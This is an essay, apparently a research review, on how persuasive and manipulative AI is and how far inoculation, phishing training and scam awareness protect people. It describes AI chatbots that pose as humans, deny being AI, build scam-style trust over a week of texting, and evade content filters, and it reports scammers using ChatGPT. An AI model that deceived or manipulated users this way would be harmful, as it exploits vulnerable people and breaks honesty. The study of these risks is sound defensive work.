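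Simulated people would solve the problem of speed if what persuades them also persuades real people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that learned to persuade one other language model and also became better at persuading two it had not trained with. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports similar transfer to unfamiliar models. These results might suggest that the training taught general principles of persuasion.

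Language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took posts from a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds, then asked eight models to play the original poster and judge the same replies. The models agreed only slightly with the real posters (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and considerably more with one another. They gave emotional appeals too little weight and favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, while people tended to prefer replies that added something new. A persuader trained on an audience of models might therefore learn to repeat people's own words back to them.

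Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched simulated people one-to-one with 391 real participants. The simulated people changed their minds more often but by smaller amounts, and their responses did not predict which comments real people would find convincing. This is a serious problem for the loop, which depends on picking the more convincing message. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), which uses simulated users for training, also warns of bias, drifting behaviour and sensitivity to the exact prompt.

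Even so, a poor simulation can be good enough. El and Zou's simulated customers all ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that agreed least with humans in Chen and colleagues' comparison, yet the sales gains made with them still carried over to real people. Choosing between two pitches for a gadget may be easier to simulate than changing someone's mind. A developer could also use simulated people to narrow the options and use real people only for the final test.

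### How much room there is above the best humans

Evolution offers another reply to the worry about novel tactics. People have depended on persuading one another for as long as they have had language, but hardly any of our ancestors needed to prove theorems. If natural selection has made humans very good at persuasion, AI may have much less room to outdo them at it than at mathematics.

Resistance presumably evolved as well. Mercier argues, crediting Richard Dawkins and a colleague, that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides on average. If listeners had usually lost by listening, they would have evolved to stop. He says chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust others. Humans can be more open because of their epistemic vigilance. Mercier agreed with his interviewer that the upper limit of persuasion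 is probably not far above what the most charismatic people alive today can achieve.

The usual objection to relying on people's evolved defences against manipulation is that they evolved in a different environment. Our tastes once guided us to a healthy diet, and now food companies exploit them. Mercier replied that even overweight people typically miss their calorie target by only about 10%, so the old instincts still work fairly well. But a small daily excess is how most people become overweight, and a chatbot that shifted someone's views slightly every day could also have a large effect over time.

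Maynard's account gives another reason to doubt the ceiling, which is that people adapted to persuaders for whom knowledge and attention took effort. But much of human vigilance is learned, and Maynard notes that people became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. They may learn to discount a chatbot's warmth in the same way, possibly within years rather than generations.

An AI could also persuade more people than any individual human can without discovering a new tactic. Suppose ten gifted persuaders can each win over 5% of the population, and no two of them succeed with the same people. A model that could imitate all ten and pick the right one for each person would win over 50%. The weak results for personalized messages suggest that picking the right one may be difficult. There is also evidence of a ceiling on how persuasive short texts can be. A Bocconi University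 article on persuasion and model size describes research in which larger models became little more persuasive once they could write a clear, relevant argument of about 200 words. The ceiling may be higher for a conversation that lasts months.

The evolutionary reply is much weaker against the worry about known tactics. An AI no better than the best human con artist could still target millions of people at once, with unlimited time for each.

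### What each worry predicts

The two worries lead to different expectations about experiments:

| What researchers could look at | If known tactics are enough | If training finds novel tactics |
|---|---|---|
| The most persuasive conversations | Experts can identify the tactics that did the work | Known tactics and ordinary arguments leave much of the effect unexplained |
| An AI held to human speed, memory and number of targets | Most of its advantage disappears | Much of its advantage remains |
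| People who have learned the known tactics | They resist better in a short exchange, but less well over months or across many attempts | They do little better, even in a short exchange |
| A model with more and more training to persuade | It uses known tactics more often or times them better | It keeps getting more persuasive while its use of known tactics levels off or falls |

If the evolutionary reply is right, a model with more training should also stop improving somewhere near the level of the best humans, at least when it has no more time or information than they do.

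If a chatbot persuaded people more than known manipulation tactics could explain, that would not be enough to show it had used a new tactic, because clear writing and useful facts also persuade people. Researchers would have to measure those too, and list the known tactics in advance. Otherwise they could label almost any new tactic as a kind of flattery or social pressure afterwards. Finding only familiar tactics in today's chatbots would also be weak evidence that more capable models won't use new ones, unless developers had trained today's chatbots through many rounds of feedback on how well they persuaded people.

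## Whether teaching people a tactic helps them resist it

If people are safer from tactics they know, teaching them a new tactic should make it harder to use on them. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea, called inoculation, since the early 1960s. They have good evidence that training helps people name a tactic on a quiz. The evidence that it helps people resist one is weaker, and very little of it comes from conversations with a chatbot.

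### From rebuttals to tactics

The psychologist William McGuire borrowed the idea from vaccination. He worked with beliefs that people have never had to defend because hardly anyone disputes them, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth. One group of participants saw weak arguments against the belief along with rebuttals, a second read only arguments in its favour, and a third got no preparation. Later they all read a strong attack on the belief. The attack had less effect on the first group than on either of the others, according to the summary in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

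Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes two mechanisms behind this. The weak attack warns people that their belief is vulnerable, and the rebuttal gives them practice in answering. Reading only that their belief is right does neither. The protection also seems to carry over to new arguments. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation worked equally well whether or not the later attack used the arguments people had practised on. This would matter a lot against a chatbot, which can always produce another argument.

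Nobody can prepare people for every false claim, so researchers have turned to teaching the tactics that many false claims share. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five 90-second cartoons, each about one tactic. The cartoons warn viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explain how the tactic works and then show a harmless example, such as a scene from *Family Guy*. Viewers don't practise a rebuttal, but players of the browser game *Bad News* get practice by spreading misinformation themselves in the game to win followers.

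Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested the cartoons on 5,416 Americans. Each person watched one of the cartoons or an unrelated video, then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The table shows how much better the cartoon viewers were at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Tactic in the cartoon | Recognizing the tactic | Rating trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
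|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People's trust judgements improved at most about half as much as their recognition did, and their sharing decisions usually improved even less. A repeat of the emotional-language study found a smaller drop, with gains of 0.67 in recognition, 0.44 in trust and 0.34 in sharing. So even minutes after the lesson, with the question of manipulation on the screen, much of what people learned to recognize didn't change what they trusted or would share.

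### What the field trials measured

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the cartoons as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 Americans watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, some of these viewers got a single quiz question, which showed them a headline and asked which manipulation technique it used. One headline claimed that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. Similar users who had not seen the advert answered the same questions.

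Across 22,632 answers, the viewers recognized the technique about 5% more often. The overall effect (Cohen's h of 0.09, or at most about 5 percentage points) was just below the 0.10 that the researchers had chosen beforehand as the smallest worthwhile effect. The effect was 0.13 for the cartoon on false dichotomies and 0.05 for the one on emotional language. This is a little discouraging for people worried about chatbots, since guilt and fear seem more useful to a companion app than false dichotomies.

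A later trial on Instagram found a much larger effect. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Its example was a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, a poll asked people to identify the tactic in another headline. Of the 403 respondents who had watched the video, 60% got it right, compared with 38% of 403 who had not, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%.

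The video itself may not have caused all of these effects. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers used people born in April, July or October as the comparison group, which seems harmless. However, they polled only viewers who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of the people it reached, and applied no similar filter to the comparison group. People who keep watching an advert about manipulation may already be better at spotting it. This selection could also explain why the viewers were three times as likely to click on a link to learn more. The poll five months later probably reached mostly different people, so it shows that the gap between the groups lasted but doesn't measure how well individuals remembered the video.

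The quiz also offered only two answers, fearmongering and false dilemma, so random guessing would be right half the time. The comparison group did worse than that, and the viewers did only 10 points better. Perhaps many people didn't know what a false dilemma was and picked it because the headline looked false. If the video mainly taught people what to call a scary headline, their scores would rise even if they were no better at resisting fearmongering.

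Both trials measured whether people could recognize one tactic in one headline when asked. People using a chatbot get no such prompt, and the chatbot, unlike a headline, can change its approach when they object. Van der Linden and colleagues call identifying a tactic only a first step towards resisting it.

Experiments with simulated social media feeds come somewhat closer to measuring resistance, because they can record what people do when nobody mentions tactics. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than tagging them as false did. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examines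 whether people who can recognize emotional manipulation when prompted also notice it spontaneously and disengage. It reports that inoculation had limited effectiveness.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

There are two ways to catch more manipulation. A person can get better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, or can simply suspect everything more. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with wartime radar operators, separates the two. It needs both the hit rate (the share of manipulative messages that someone flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest messages that they also flag). A common measure of discrimination is

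d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The table applies it to invented numbers.

| | Before training | After training, if people only become more suspicious | After training, if people discriminate better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages flagged | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Honest messages flagged | 30% | 46% | 30% |
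| d′ | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.20 |

A study that counted only the manipulative messages people caught would find the same 15-point improvement in both cases. Suppose the suspicious group reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative. After training, its members catch 75 of these instead of 60, but they also flag 414 honest messages instead of 270. Their flags are therefore slightly less reliable than before, since 15% of the messages they flag are manipulative, down from 18%.

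Subtracting false alarms from hits doesn't fully solve the problem. A trusting group that flags 19% of manipulative messages and 5% of honest ones has a gap of 14 points and a d′ of about 0.77. If the group becomes more suspicious and flags 60% and 30%, the gap grows to 30 points but d′ barely changes. The laboratory studies of the cartoons used average differences of this kind.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection methods to reanalyse the available data on the game *Bad News*. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that they found the game made players more suspicious of all news in nearly every experiment, but improved their ability to tell true news from false in only two. In one small experiment, the increase in suspicion was very large (d = 1.40), while the change in that ability was indistinguishable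 from zero.

Seabrooke and colleagues doubt both of the exceptions. One compared fake headlines with true stories so well known that players already rated them near the top of the reliability scale. The other, with 1,002 participants in India, used different headlines before and after the game, and the later ones may have been easier. They repeated this second study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them. Participants did not get better at telling true headlines from fake ones (they scored 0.73 before and 0.72 after, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but they also did not become more suspicious. The experiment was too small to detect a slight benefit and, like the original, it used two true and six fake headlines per test, which is very few for measuring judgement.

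Researchers who favour inoculation replied with a larger reanalysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied the critics' own method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling credible from non-credible information, without making them more suspicious overall. An earlier meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found an improvement, though only 12 of its 42 studies measured this ability, and 35 tested people immediately. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies that overlap with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news too.

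Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the reply strong but not decisive. The 33 experiments came from one extended research group, so a shared flaw could affect all of them. If their examples of misinformation were all unrealistically obvious, for instance, people could learn to spot those and little else. Stafford also points to an independent study that collected its own data and found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling good information from bad. The larger reanalysis probably shows that inoculation can improve judgement of the kind of posts these researchers write. It doesn't show whether inoculation helps with messages that someone has worked hard to disguise, which are what people fear from capable AI.

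The two field trials can't settle the dispute. The YouTube quiz contained no honest headlines, and its emotional-language questions offered "none of these" as an answer, so people could have scored higher just by being more suspicious. On Instagram, both answer options named a tactic, so suspicion alone wouldn't have raised the score, but calling everything fearmongering would have.

Extra suspicion might protect people even from AI persuasion tactics that nobody has described, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the tactic. But it would also lead people to reject more good advice, including advice from an honest chatbot about a drug interaction or a scam.

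### How quickly the effect fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans, using texts, the game *Bad News* and videos. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, the game's effect was no longer detectable after nine days. After a month, the text's effect was uncertain, while the video's remained. A 30-second video worked as well as one of nearly two minutes. In every case the effect fell fastest in the first few days.

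What people remembered predicted their later resistance better than how motivated they felt. A reminder of the tactics after ten days preserved the video's full effect at one month. Repeating either the original video or only the warning that misinformation was a threat preserved about 86% of it. These figures are less certain because up to 60% of participants in one of the experiments had dropped out by then. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) cites an earlier result in which the effects of *Bad News* lasted up to 13 weeks with regular reminders.

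*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports a similar explanation for the benefit of a different game. Players got better at recognizing misinformation because they had learned more about persuasion, and a feeling of threat did not explain the improvement. That fits Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge better than it fits McGuire's idea that people need to feel under attack. The benefit had disappeared by the follow-up, even though the game ran over five days.

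So inoculation seems to need repeating, like revision for an exam. Reminders are cheap, and the Instagram advert cost $8.25 per thousand showings. But a companion app talks to its users every day, and a public campaign can hardly remind them that often about every tactic the app might use.

### Training people with AI, and against it

AI can deliver the training as well as manipulate people. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rebuttals of two kinds of rumour about the 2024 American election, inaccurate voter rolls and voting by non-citizens. In the two weeks before the vote, 5,432 registered voters were given either a rebuttal or material on an unrelated topic, which they read or discussed with a chatbot. They then read real published articles that spread the rumours.

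The rebuttals lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and the reduction was 0.20 points when YouGov questioned people again after the election. The effect is small, but it is a change in belief, which is closer to resistance than being able to name a tactic. Agreement with the other kind of rumour, which people's rebuttals hadn't covered, fell even more (0.48 and 0.44 points). This is good evidence that protection against one claim about election fraud extends to similar claims. It is weaker evidence that someone who has learned to spot guilt trips will also notice false urgency. The chatbot did no better than the plain article at reducing belief in the rumours, but only about one person in nine got the article, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

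Szabó and colleagues let people practise by arguing with a chatbot, which took the wrong side of a question, such as whether binge drinking is harmful, and led them to refute it. On other topics, the same 61 participants prepared by reading an essay, prepared by writing rebuttals, or did not prepare at all. Immediately after each condition, they read a persuasive essay full of misinformation. Their certainty in the truth then fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale when they had argued with the chatbot and by 2.2 points when they had not prepared.

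However, a test across all four conditions found no significant difference (p = .09). When the researchers accounted for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.3 points and could easily have been chance. The chatbot in this experiment also adapted to each person during training, while the attack was a fixed essay.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of training against an AI persuader. They developed LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players guess the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and choose which of two answers a reward system would score higher. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personalization. Fan and colleagues chose to train people partly because labeling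 messages as AI-written doesn't reliably reduce their influence.

After either the tutorial or an 11-minute video on the history of AI, 274 American adults talked to a persuasive GPT-4o chatbot in one of three situations. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without stating a reason, or helped them book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" ones. The chatbot had each person's demographic information and used it to tailor its messages. Conversations in the two money situations lasted six to ten turns.

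The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96, p = .045). If the chatbot would persuade 50% of untrained people, this means it would persuade about 37% of trained people, with a confidence interval of 26% to 49%. Trained people were persuaded less often in all three situations, but with only about 46 people in each combination of training and situation, the experiment can't show that the tutorial worked in any particular one.

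Participants also knew that the money wasn't real, and they talked to the chatbot soon after the training, when the effects of inoculation are usually strongest. The result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The tutorial reduced persuasion by both the charity and the chatbot that asked for money without citing a cause, which looks like the extra suspicion the critics of *Bad News* describe. Training may also have helped people distinguish between the two, but the evidence is weak. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more than untrained ones to the charity ($72 against $62) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages exclude everyone who refused, and few people paid the chatbot with no cause.

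It is also unclear how the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their own understanding of AI higher, but this didn't explain who resisted. Trained participants picked the hotel chatbot's favoured hotel less often than untrained participants, yet rated the chatbot as more truthful and more persuasive. A language model labelled 23% of this chatbot's sentences as biased presentation of information and 15% as using scarcity. If trained participants resisted because they recognized these tactics, they should presumably have trusted the chatbot less. Perhaps they just took more care over the choice, since they spent longer talking to the chatbot.

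Komissarov thinks tutorials may not be enough. Telling students that chatbots make things up resembles McGuire's less effective treatment, in which people read only supporting arguments, whereas being fooled by a chatbot in a low-stakes exercise resembles the weakened attack. Komissarov says that applying inoculation to AI is empirically untested. McGuire's experiments protected beliefs people already held, but inoculation against AI also has to help people who may have no settled opinion to defend, such as someone asking a chatbot which hotel to book or whether to leave a partner.

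### A persuader that adapts to the training

The attacks in these experiments were not adapted to the defence. Fan and colleagues' chatbot could react to what people typed, but it had the same instructions whether or not they had taken the tutorial, and it had not been trained on conversations with people who had taken it. A company that rewards its chatbot for keeping users would unintentionally train it to get around whatever those users had learned. If a public campaign taught everyone to spot "before you go" hooks, those hooks would start to fail, and training would shift the chatbot towards other hooks that still worked.

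A chatbot can also adapt within a conversation. When a user objects that it is trying to make them feel guilty, it can apologize, praise them for noticing, and later try a different tactic. The praise might work better on someone who is proud of having taken the course.

A useful trial would give half its participants inoculation training and half an unrelated lesson. Half of each group would then talk to a fixed persuader, and the other half to one that developers had trained on earlier conversations with inoculated people. If training cuts the fixed persuader's success rate from 50% to 37% and does nothing against the adaptive one, detecting the difference would take about 1,750 people by the usual statistical standards, compared with the 274 in Fan and colleagues' study. If adaptation removes only half of the protection, it would take about 7,000.

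The trial would also need an honest adviser, to show whether trained people reject good advice as well, and a follow-up after a month or more. Some of the adaptive persuaders should use only the tactics in the lesson. If those still persuade trained people, knowing a tactic is a weak defence against an AI that uses it well. If only the unrestricted ones succeed, experts could read the conversations to see what replaced the taught tactics. They might find old tricks that the lesson left out, which a longer lesson could cover, or they might be unable to say what changed people's minds.

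## Whether scam awareness holds against automated fraud

Fraud is a favourable test of whether people are safer from tactics they know, because police, banks and journalists have publicized the common scams for decades. The results are also easier to measure than a change of mind, since researchers can count who clicked a link or did what a stranger asked. If awareness doesn't protect people from fraud, it probably won't protect them from a chatbot that just keeps them talking.

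### Phishing training at a hospital

A phishing email is meant to get its reader to click a link that installs malicious software or collects a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining what they missed. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees got one imitation a month. The hospital randomly assigned each of them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked.

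Staff in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Training made almost no difference to the click rate on the vacation email, which was about 31.0% in the control group and averaged 30.8% in the training groups.

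The 1.7-point figure understates how much the page helped people who saw it, because the average includes many who had never seen it. Only staff who clicked got training, and fewer than 10% had clicked by the end of the first month (56% had by the end of the eighth). But most of those who saw the page ignored it. More than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and staff finished only 24% of the lessons.

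People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking a phishing link later than those who were given one but didn't finish it. Good training may work when people complete it, or careful people may be both more likely to finish a lesson and less likely to click. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such benefit.

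The hospital's annual security course is harder to ignore because it is compulsory, but people who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. This comparison is weaker evidence because nobody randomized when people took the course.

These employees had heard of phishing and knew the hospital ran such exercises, but most presumably had no reason to think about phishing while reading about their holidays. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training worked no better than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed again, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from reminding people to be careful. There was a similar gap in the inoculation trials between what people could identify on a quiz and what they did with that knowledge.

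Not every click would have led to a theft, because some of these people would have stopped at a page that asked for their password. But an attacker may need only one person who doesn't stop, and can try again every month.

People presumably wrote these emails, since the exercise began only weeks after ChatGPT's release. The results show how well awareness works against attackers who have little help from AI. The vacation email got 17 times as many clicks as the password email, which suggests that a model that helped an unskilled attacker write the first instead of the second would do far more harm than the training prevented. The experiment does not show that AI could write a lure much stronger than the vacation email.

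### How a romance scam works from the inside

Romance baiting takes weeks, while phishing relies on a single careless moment. The scammer becomes the victim's friend or partner by text message, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) begins with interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

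The insiders described scams run like an assembly line. Workers send huge numbers of opening messages, such as texts that appear to have reached a wrong number, and find out each person's job, family situation and investment experience. They then spend weeks or months building trust with the promising targets. Once a target trusts them, a senior specialist takes over the conversation. The specialist shows the victim some early profits, often lets them withdraw real money, and then presses for larger sums.

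In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust. Nearly all of this work was text conversation that followed a playbook, so Gressel and colleagues argue that language models could take it over. The figure covers only that division and doesn't show how much of the work AI was already doing. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish their writing and draft replies. None reported an AI that ran a whole relationship by itself, and trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

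The workers also drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. Some sceptical people may therefore be safe because scammers don't have time to keep working on them. Automated conversation could remove that protection even if people stayed just as aware of scams.

### A week of texting with an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust. They told volunteers that the experiment was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each of two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The 22 people who finished didn't know that one of the strangers was an AI.

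Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI's messages, and the researchers built software around the model to make it pass for a person. The software split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, summarized each day's conversation for later use and went offline at night. If the volunteer fell silent, it could send a friendly message to restart the conversation. The human partners worked at the lead researcher's university and had six hours of training. Both the AI and the human partners followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic.

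On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the humans with 18%. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the humans. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One said of it, "it was almost addictive".

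The result for trust is fairly convincing for such a small experiment (p = .007), but the result for the app is much less so. The app percentages correspond to about ten people who did what the AI asked and four who did what the human asked. By a standard test for paired results, that difference is statistically significant only if all four also did what the AI asked.

The requests also differed. The human recommended a game, while the AI asked people to try an app that it said it had written. The researchers wanted to avoid making volunteers suspicious with two identical requests, but trying a friend's own project is a favour, and many people would do that more readily than install a game. A fairer test would have swapped the requests for half of the volunteers.

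Other features of the experiment make it hard to say how a real scam would go. The human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI could get a stranger interested and keep them interested. Installing an app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings, and participants in university research have good reason to think nobody will rob them. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably better with technology than many scam victims.

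According to Greenberg, only one volunteer concluded without help that their partner was an AI. The AI talked several others out of their doubts. It forgot one person's name and introduced itself twice, and people accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today."

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had explained away at the time. But volunteers who guessed would have been right only half the time, so the partners must have really differed. The volunteers could recognize the AI once someone asked which partner it was, much as people can name a tactic when a quiz prompts them to, but nobody asked them during the week.

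Software did no better at recognizing the scam. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three filters that AI companies offer to developers. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, but never because they detected the scam. One filter, for example, classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. By contrast, Meta's filter flagged 98% of fake tax demands. The romance-baiting test is harsh, because the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, and a filter that flagged every warm, attentive conversation would also flag real friendships.

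### Separating skill from scale

An automated scammer could do more harm by being more persuasive or by talking to more people. The table separates these two effects with an illustrative calculation, which assumes that a human can hold 10 conversations at once and an AI 1,000, and uses the success rates from the app experiment. The last row assumes that training reduces the odds of being persuaded by 42%, as Fan and colleagues' tutorial did.

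| Who runs the conversations | Conversations | Share who comply | People who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human operator | 10 | 18% | 1.8 |
| An AI no more persuasive than the human | 1,000 | 18% | 180 |
| An AI as persuasive as the one in the experiment | 1,000 | 46% | 460 |
| The same AI, if everyone had the training | 1,000 | 33% | 330 |

The AI in the third row succeeds with 256 times as many people as the human operator, mostly because it holds 100 times as many conversations. Its greater skill multiplies its successes by only about 2.6. Training prevents 130 cases, which is worthwhile, but it would have to prevent more than 99% of the AI's successes to reduce them to the number one human achieves.

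The factor depends heavily on the assumptions. Real operators manage dozens of conversations, and if each manages 50, the AI's advantage falls from 256 times to 51 times. The estimate of skill is also uncertain, because it comes from those 22 volunteers and their mismatched requests. Scale still matters more than skill in either case, and would remain an advantage even if the AI were slightly less persuasive than a person.

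Losses would rise by less than the table suggests. A gang can already hold more conversations by trafficking more people, so automation helps only if it makes each conversation cheaper or easier to hide. Many scammers would also compete for the same lonely people. If senior staff still have to carry out the theft, they can't deal with 460 trusting victims at once. They would probably pick the richest, so the amount stolen might rise more than the number of people robbed.

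### Which warning signs are left

AI has made much of the familiar advice about scams unreliable, because that advice tells people to look for signs of a careless or foreign scammer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes scammers using ChatGPT to make their messages "less obviously non-native". Contradictions are probably rarer too, because a model can reread the conversation before it replies. Slow replies used to suggest that a scammer was busy with other targets, but the AI in the texting experiment replied so fast that the researchers had to slow it down.

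Old advice about spotting scams can be harmful. Someone who has learned that scam messages are full of mistakes may assume a well-written one is honest, or take typos in a chat as proof that a person is typing.

Asking whether the other party is an AI doesn't help much. In 2025, Gressel and colleagues put five such questions to three models that had instructions to pose as human, and none ever admitted to being an AI. Greenberg reports that when they repeated the test with newer models in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted it. Claude Opus 5 denied it when asked simply, but told the truth when the question included a reminder that using AI to deceive people is unethical. Anthropic told Greenberg that Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 97% of the company's simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that those simulations probably included the request for money, which is easier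 for a model to recognize than weeks of friendly talk. Even a truthful answer would reveal only whether the partner was an AI, so a human scammer would pass the test.

Other warning signs survive because fraud depends on them. A scammer has to ask for money, or for something that leads to it, such as a password. They also need to hide who they are, since a victim who knew could report them to the police. Keeping the victim quiet is nearly as important, because a friend who heard the story might recognize the scam at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) documents instructions to keep conversations secret, along with guaranteed returns, expiring bonuses and fees to pay before collecting a reward.

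Urgency may be a less durable warning sign. Human scammers rush victims because they have quotas to meet and because a victim who takes time to think may talk to someone. An AI that can easily wait months has less reason to hurry anyone.

This partly supports the Maryland attorney general's warning about AI-generated voices, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The warning said that people can learn to spot and avoid every kind of imposter scam, whatever technology the fraudster uses. That is too optimistic about recognizing a fake voice, which the same warning calls very difficult. It is more reasonable about refusing the request that follows, because a person who never sends money to anyone they have met only online doesn't need to work out whether the voice, the photographs or the affection are real.

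Such a rule is hard to follow because people have to apply it when they least want to. In a romance scam, the request for money comes after weeks of trust, and the victim may already have tested the investment by withdrawing some of the profits. The transfer may not feel like sending money to a stranger. A bank can still help by delaying it, even if the victim suspects nothing.

Most other manipulation lacks even this warning sign. A companion app that uses guilt and curiosity to keep someone talking never has to ask for a bank transfer, and neither does a chatbot that gradually changes someone's politics. Learning to refuse the request that fraud depends on therefore won't protect people from either.

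### The frauds of 2026

OpenAI's report on the banned accounts describes a fake dating service that ran adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, human scammers, using ChatGPT and some automated messages, persuaded them to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim at the end. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and that the targeted adverts did much to attract them.

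The Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar* argues that the only lasting personal defence is to distrust any contact you didn't initiate. That would protect against a wrong-number text or a call from a fake bank. It is less helpful against the dating service, because a man who clicked on an advert and chose from a menu of women could easily think he had initiated the contact.

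The same report describes a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to fraud. Fake law firms offered to recover the money and promised to charge nothing until they succeeded, then asked for fees in advance. They also sent bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. People who have just lost their savings to a scam are about as aware of scams as anyone, and these scammers used that loss to approach them.

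In July 2026, OpenAI reported banning another network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, after a tip from WhatsApp. Its workers posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers demanding fines, and used ChatGPT to translate their messages and forge documents. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Individual victims apparently lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI knows this only from the scammers' own messages and couldn't verify it.

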